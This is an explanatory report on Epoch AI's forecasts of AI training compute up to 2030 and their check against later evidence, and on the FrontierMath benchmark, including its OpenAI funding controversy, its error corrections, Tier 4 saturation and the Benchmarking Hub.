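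A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ training tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size rumored for GPT-4, training would take about 230 million steps. For the run to finish in nine months, each step could take a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 830 layers. A model of that size would need roughly that many layers, so it is about the largest a developer could train in that time, using 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

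A real cluster of this size would also have to pass results between servers, which raises the minimum to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰. Larger batches would raise the limit, up to a point. Even the bottom of the 80% range is 15 times the 2030 target, so latency would not become a problem until the following decade.

### The evidence since 2024

If training compute grows 4.1 times a year from Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a run would reach about 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used three times as much compute as the trend predicted when it came out in July 2025, but the trend has since passed it. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since developers may not have disclosed larger runs.

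Hardware did not prevent a larger run. Colossus 2, a Memphis data center owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the speed assumed in the 2024 report, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days. In six months it could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend line does not reach until late 2028. These figures assume that the whole site works as one cluster, which it may not.

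Campuses of 1 to 5 GW were assumed to exist by 2030, and the low end of that range has been reached about four years early. The largest campus by power is New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW before cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, though this rate is based on only ten record-holders. The next big jump should come in late 2027 or early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents. A six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need more than four sites of that size.

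Energy efficiency also looks at least as good as the team assumed. Colossus 2 draws 946 MW before cooling, or about 630 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with nearly 1,400 in a cluster of actual H100s. This improvement is already more than half of the fourfold gain expected by 2030. New Carlisle is less efficient, using more power than Colossus 2 for roughly half the computing capacity.

The capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, within the range of 1.9 to 2.9 implied by the team's assumptions about chip numbers and speed. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, around two-thirds of them that year. Even if yearly sales only doubled each year, the total would pass 400 million by the end of 2029. The team's median case needs about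 385 million, of which 100 million is 26%.

The 26% figure has held up worst. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but its AI laboratory probably used less than half of that. No developer seems to devote 80% of its compute to one run, either. Epoch AI has found that AI's power use divides about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. If a company with 15% of the world's AI compute put a third of it into one run, that run would use 5% of the world's total.

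If the world has 400 million H100-equivalents, 5% of them is 20 million, which is still enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A training run could therefore reach the target with a much smaller share of the world's chips, provided chip sales keep doubling. But there may not be enough power for that, since 400 million H100-equivalents would draw about 170 GW even at four times the H100's efficiency. The team was probably right to expect power to run short before chips.

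### Later forecasts

Epoch AI studied power demand again in August 2025 with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates the growth in power demand by dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and in the length of runs. At past rates, power demand grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, each year.

Runs cannot keep getting longer at that pace, because a model that takes most of a year to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Epoch AI has warned that runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Developers would then need larger clusters to stay on trend. In the joint forecast, the power demand of the largest runs therefore grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, from 100–150 MW in 2025 to 4–16 GW in 2030. The 2024 report's figure of 6 GW is near the low end of that range. The forecast covers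 only demand, and EPRI did not model whether the grid could deliver that much power. EPRI thought more than 50 GW for all AI in the United States was plausible by 2030, well above the 30 GW in the 2024 report.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models when it was published. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. The report does not independently confirm Epoch's 2024 research, because the same institute extended much the same trends.

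### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Some of the arguments against the trend also come from Epoch AI, which argued in a newsletter that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They will fund one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer than the last. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a very large data center takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. On this estimate, every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of delay, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to about 2035.

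Training runs could avoid the effect for a year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their compute. There is little sign of the delay so far. Gigawatt sites do take about two years to build, which matches the newsletter's assumption, but the projected date for Hyperion has moved from the newsletter's estimate of late 2029 or 2030 to January 2028. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, which is faster than the 2.2-fold growth the argument started from.

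Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, identifies money as the limit on the growth of training runs. The cost of the largest training system was growing 2.35 times a year, and at that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure borderline plausible and the second out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year.

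This threatens the 2030 estimate less than it seems to. Nesov's 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10²⁹ in the 8-bit arithmetic that Sevilla's team assumed. Two more years of growth at 1.4 times a year would double that to 2 × 10²⁹. If Nesov is right, the slowdown comes just after the period the 2024 report covers. Revenue has also grown faster than most people expected. Anthropic's was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $45 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year.

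Nesov's point about text is more damaging. Many current models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. Such models need less compute for the same performance but more data, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens support a run of only about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a twelfth of the 2024 figure. The 240 figure combines two results and extrapolates them well beyond the scales at which they were measured, so it could be far off. But Sevilla's team knew of the problem, thought it could lower the data limit at least tenfold, and set it aside. If the ratio is even roughly right, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP depends on video, repeated text or synthetic data.

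The world's supply of AI compute also limits how fast the leading companies can grow. They have expanded faster than that supply partly by taking a larger share of it. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and it would have to more than double every year for the companies to keep quadrupling their compute.

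### Whether one training run is still the right unit

The 2024 report measures progress by the largest training run. This made sense when most of the compute behind a model went into one long pass over text. Since late 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the graded results. Much of that compute goes to generating the attempts. These attempts serve as training data, which loosens the data limit, and the work may be easier to spread over several sites than pre-training.

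The best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Yet the largest known training run has hardly grown since early 2025, when xAI used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3. Undisclosed runs could explain part of this, but developers can also use a large site for many smaller jobs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

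Serving users takes the same chips as training. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A company that can sell every token it generates loses revenue when it reserves chips for a record training run, which makes the assumed 80% for training even less likely.

A developer's total compute is therefore now a better guide than its largest training run to how fast AI will improve. The largest run still matters for planning power supplies, because pre-training needs a great deal of electricity at once, and often in one place, while a company can serve its users from data centers around the world.

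## FrontierMath and the Benchmarking Hub

Training compute measures the resources used to train a model, so Epoch AI needed tests to measure what models could do. By 2024 the usual mathematics tests had become too easy. The best models scored above 90% on both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, on 8 November 2024.

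### Problems a program can check

Epoch AI developed the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers and Fields medalists (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Each answer had to be one that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. A guess also had to have less than a 1% chance of being right, so the answers are mostly large numbers or complicated objects.

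Other experts then reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity, difficulty and possible shortcuts. Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which it compared to the error rate of other major benchmarks. The problems fall into three tiers. Tier 1 problems are about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 problems suit advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 problems resemble early doctoral research.

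In one of the public sample problems, the solver must find a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the equation p(x) = p(y) describes at least three separate curves, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must be odd and have real coefficients, with a leading coefficient of 1 and a linear coefficient of −19. The answer is p(19).

For any polynomial, the equation holds when x = y, so that line is always one of the curves. For most polynomials of degree 19, all the other solutions form a single curve. There are two families of exceptions. One consists of x¹⁹ and its close relatives, which give only straight lines, so the problem rules them out. The other consists of Chebyshev polynomials, and the one that meets all the conditions has this property:

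p(z + 1/z) = z¹⁹ + 1/z¹⁹

It gives the line x = y and nine other curves. The value of p(19) comes from a sequence that starts with 2 and 19, in which each new term is 19 times the last one minus the one before it. The sequence continues 359, 6,802, 128,879, and p(19) is its twentieth term, 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

The calculation takes a few lines of Python. The hard part is proving that no other polynomial qualifies. But a model that guesses a Chebyshev polynomial without this proof will submit the same 25-digit number and get full credit.

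At FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could write and run Python code, look at the results and try again. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields medalists, looked at some of the research-level problems, and their comments don't cover the easier tiers. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging" and thought that, without a real expert, the only way to solve them in the near term was for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work with AI and algebra software. Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw, though none were really in his area. He thought they were at a different level from olympiad problems.

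### What a correct answer leaves out

Checking only the final answer makes grading easy and consistent. However, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that it is unclear how well such tests measure mathematical reasoning, since a model can get the right answer from memory, pattern matching or a shortcut. FrontierMath's rule against guessing only partly helps, because an educated guess like the one in the sample problem can have a much better than 1 in 100 chance of being right.

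When Epoch AI added a fourth tier to FrontierMath in 2025, models had solved three of the tier's problems, but their solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, has experts grade complete written proofs instead. In October 2026, thirty reviewers judged five systems on ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven correctly, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine, so by then the best systems could usually justify their answers too. Their writing was weaker, with faults that a benchmark checking only final answers cannot detect. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average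 scores.

### OpenAI's funding and access

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. OpenAI then commissioned the 300 problems that form its core. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to their statements and solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

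Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. It disclosed those facts in January 2025, after contributors and outside researchers raised concerns.

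Critics had two main complaints. Many of the mathematicians had decided to contribute without knowing about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had also announced a record score on a test whose solutions it held and its competitors did not. Both organizations replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement. The agreement also would not clearly rule out subtler uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the problems.

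Epoch AI said that it had needed funding to build a benchmark of this size and had approached several potential funders. It admitted that it had communicated poorly. The contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

Epoch AI also prepared a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Both organizations cited this set as a safeguard, but it was unfinished in January 2025, so they could not use it to verify the o3 score.

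Later results give some evidence that access did not help OpenAI much. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20 entirely. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* similarly reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were in the withheld set. If the models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. However, the withheld problems may be easier, and both models came out well after o3.

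o3 scored much lower in Epoch AI's own test, solving about 10% of the problems when OpenAI released the model in April 2025. Epoch AI had not been involved in OpenAI's test, so its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* could only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used more computation per problem or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and make repeated attempts). OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

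The change of problems cannot explain the whole difference between the scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, which would still be about 16% of 290 if o3 had failed every added problem. OpenAI had also changed the model, tuning the released version for speed and everyday use. The two scores are therefore compatible, but the higher one was a poor guide to the released model's performance. In September 2025, the best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 24.83%, by GPT-5, so released models took about nine months to reach the level OpenAI had announced.

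### Tier 4 and the corrected problems

In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. Epoch AI said that AI might not solve some of them for decades, but within 14 months AI systems had solved every problem that remained in the tier.

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
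| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician (Google) | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The testing conditions varied. Epoch AI's standard setup limits a model to a million tokens per problem, ten times the limit before November 2025. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Google's system had no limit on tokens or model calls, though Epoch AI entered the problems itself so that the developers could not see them. OpenAI reported the GPT-6 Astra score itself.

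The jump from 48% to 88% also reflects corrections to the test. Epoch AI began an audit because OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than expected. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked the models' findings. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the AI review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

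The final count was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision on 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. This is eight times the error rate Epoch AI had estimated at launch. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

These errors could make a model lose points for correct work. In January, Epoch AI had found a mistake in the statement of one public sample problem, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. When the revision came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that all scores rose on the corrected set but the ranking of models stayed about the same.

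The launch result holds up because even if errors made 42% of the problems impossible to get right, a model that scored 2% would have solved only about 3.4% of the sound ones. The effect is much larger for high scores. About 38% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, so Google's system, which scored 48%, may have solved as many as three-quarters of the sound ones. Part of the apparent increase between May and June therefore came from the correction.

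Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected tier, or 97.6%. Epoch AI called the tier saturated because AI models had, between them, now solved every problem at least once. Astra had solved the last unsolved one. That problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said earlier systems had always looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

Few people expected this pace. On a forecasting panel in August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. As Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast was too low even without the corrections, since models had passed 32% on the original problems a year earlier than he predicted.

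Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and had often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. Todd had also not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

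### Unsolved problems

Epoch AI's main successor to these tiers is FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in January 2026. It consists of research problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI expanded it to 50 problems in July, when AI had solved three, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 31 July 2026. A model cannot have learned the answer to an unsolved problem in training.

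A second successor, FrontierMath Erdős, followed on 1 September. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose its 68 problems from significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that a model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, which avoids the weakness of checking only answers. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300.

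A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of over $220,000. The score is low partly because using Lean takes extra work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

### The Benchmarking Hub

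On 27 November 2024, less than three weeks after FrontierMath, Epoch AI (2024) launched the Benchmarking Hub with two tests. GPQA Diamond has doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest questions from the MATH benchmark of high-school competition problems. Epoch AI chose both tests because they were easy to run, widely used and not yet saturated.

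Epoch AI ran the tests itself because most published scores came from the companies that made the models, and small differences in method can change a score greatly. Anthropic, for example, reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. It thought the settings explained the difference but could not tell which ones, because developers often do not publish them.

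The Benchmarking Hub's own settings also affect the results. A few weak models scored about 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they did not write their answers in the required format. Testing every model the same way makes comparisons more consistent, but scores still depend partly on how well the setup suits each model.

In February 2025, Epoch AI began publishing logs that show the prompt, the model's response and the score for each question, as it described in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). It also shared its testing code, which uses Inspect, an open-source program from the UK government. Outsiders can therefore look for grading mistakes. For FrontierMath, however, the logs cover only the public problems, since publishing the others would spoil the test. Outside checking would have been most useful for this benchmark,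 given how many errors it turned out to contain.

The Hub also has commercial ties. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath in July 2025, though Epoch AI kept control over what it published. The model scored 2% on Tier 4, where eight of its 48 attempts had technical errors.

Single benchmarks stop being useful once the best models solve nearly everything, so Epoch AI combines results from many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is the one that Ho, Denain and colleagues used in 2025. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

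score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. The values of all three are chosen to best fit all the known results together. An old model and a new one can then appear on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between values on the scale matter.

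In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with a score of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was four points behind. A single score can hide large differences between subjects, so Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a company choosing a model to write code.
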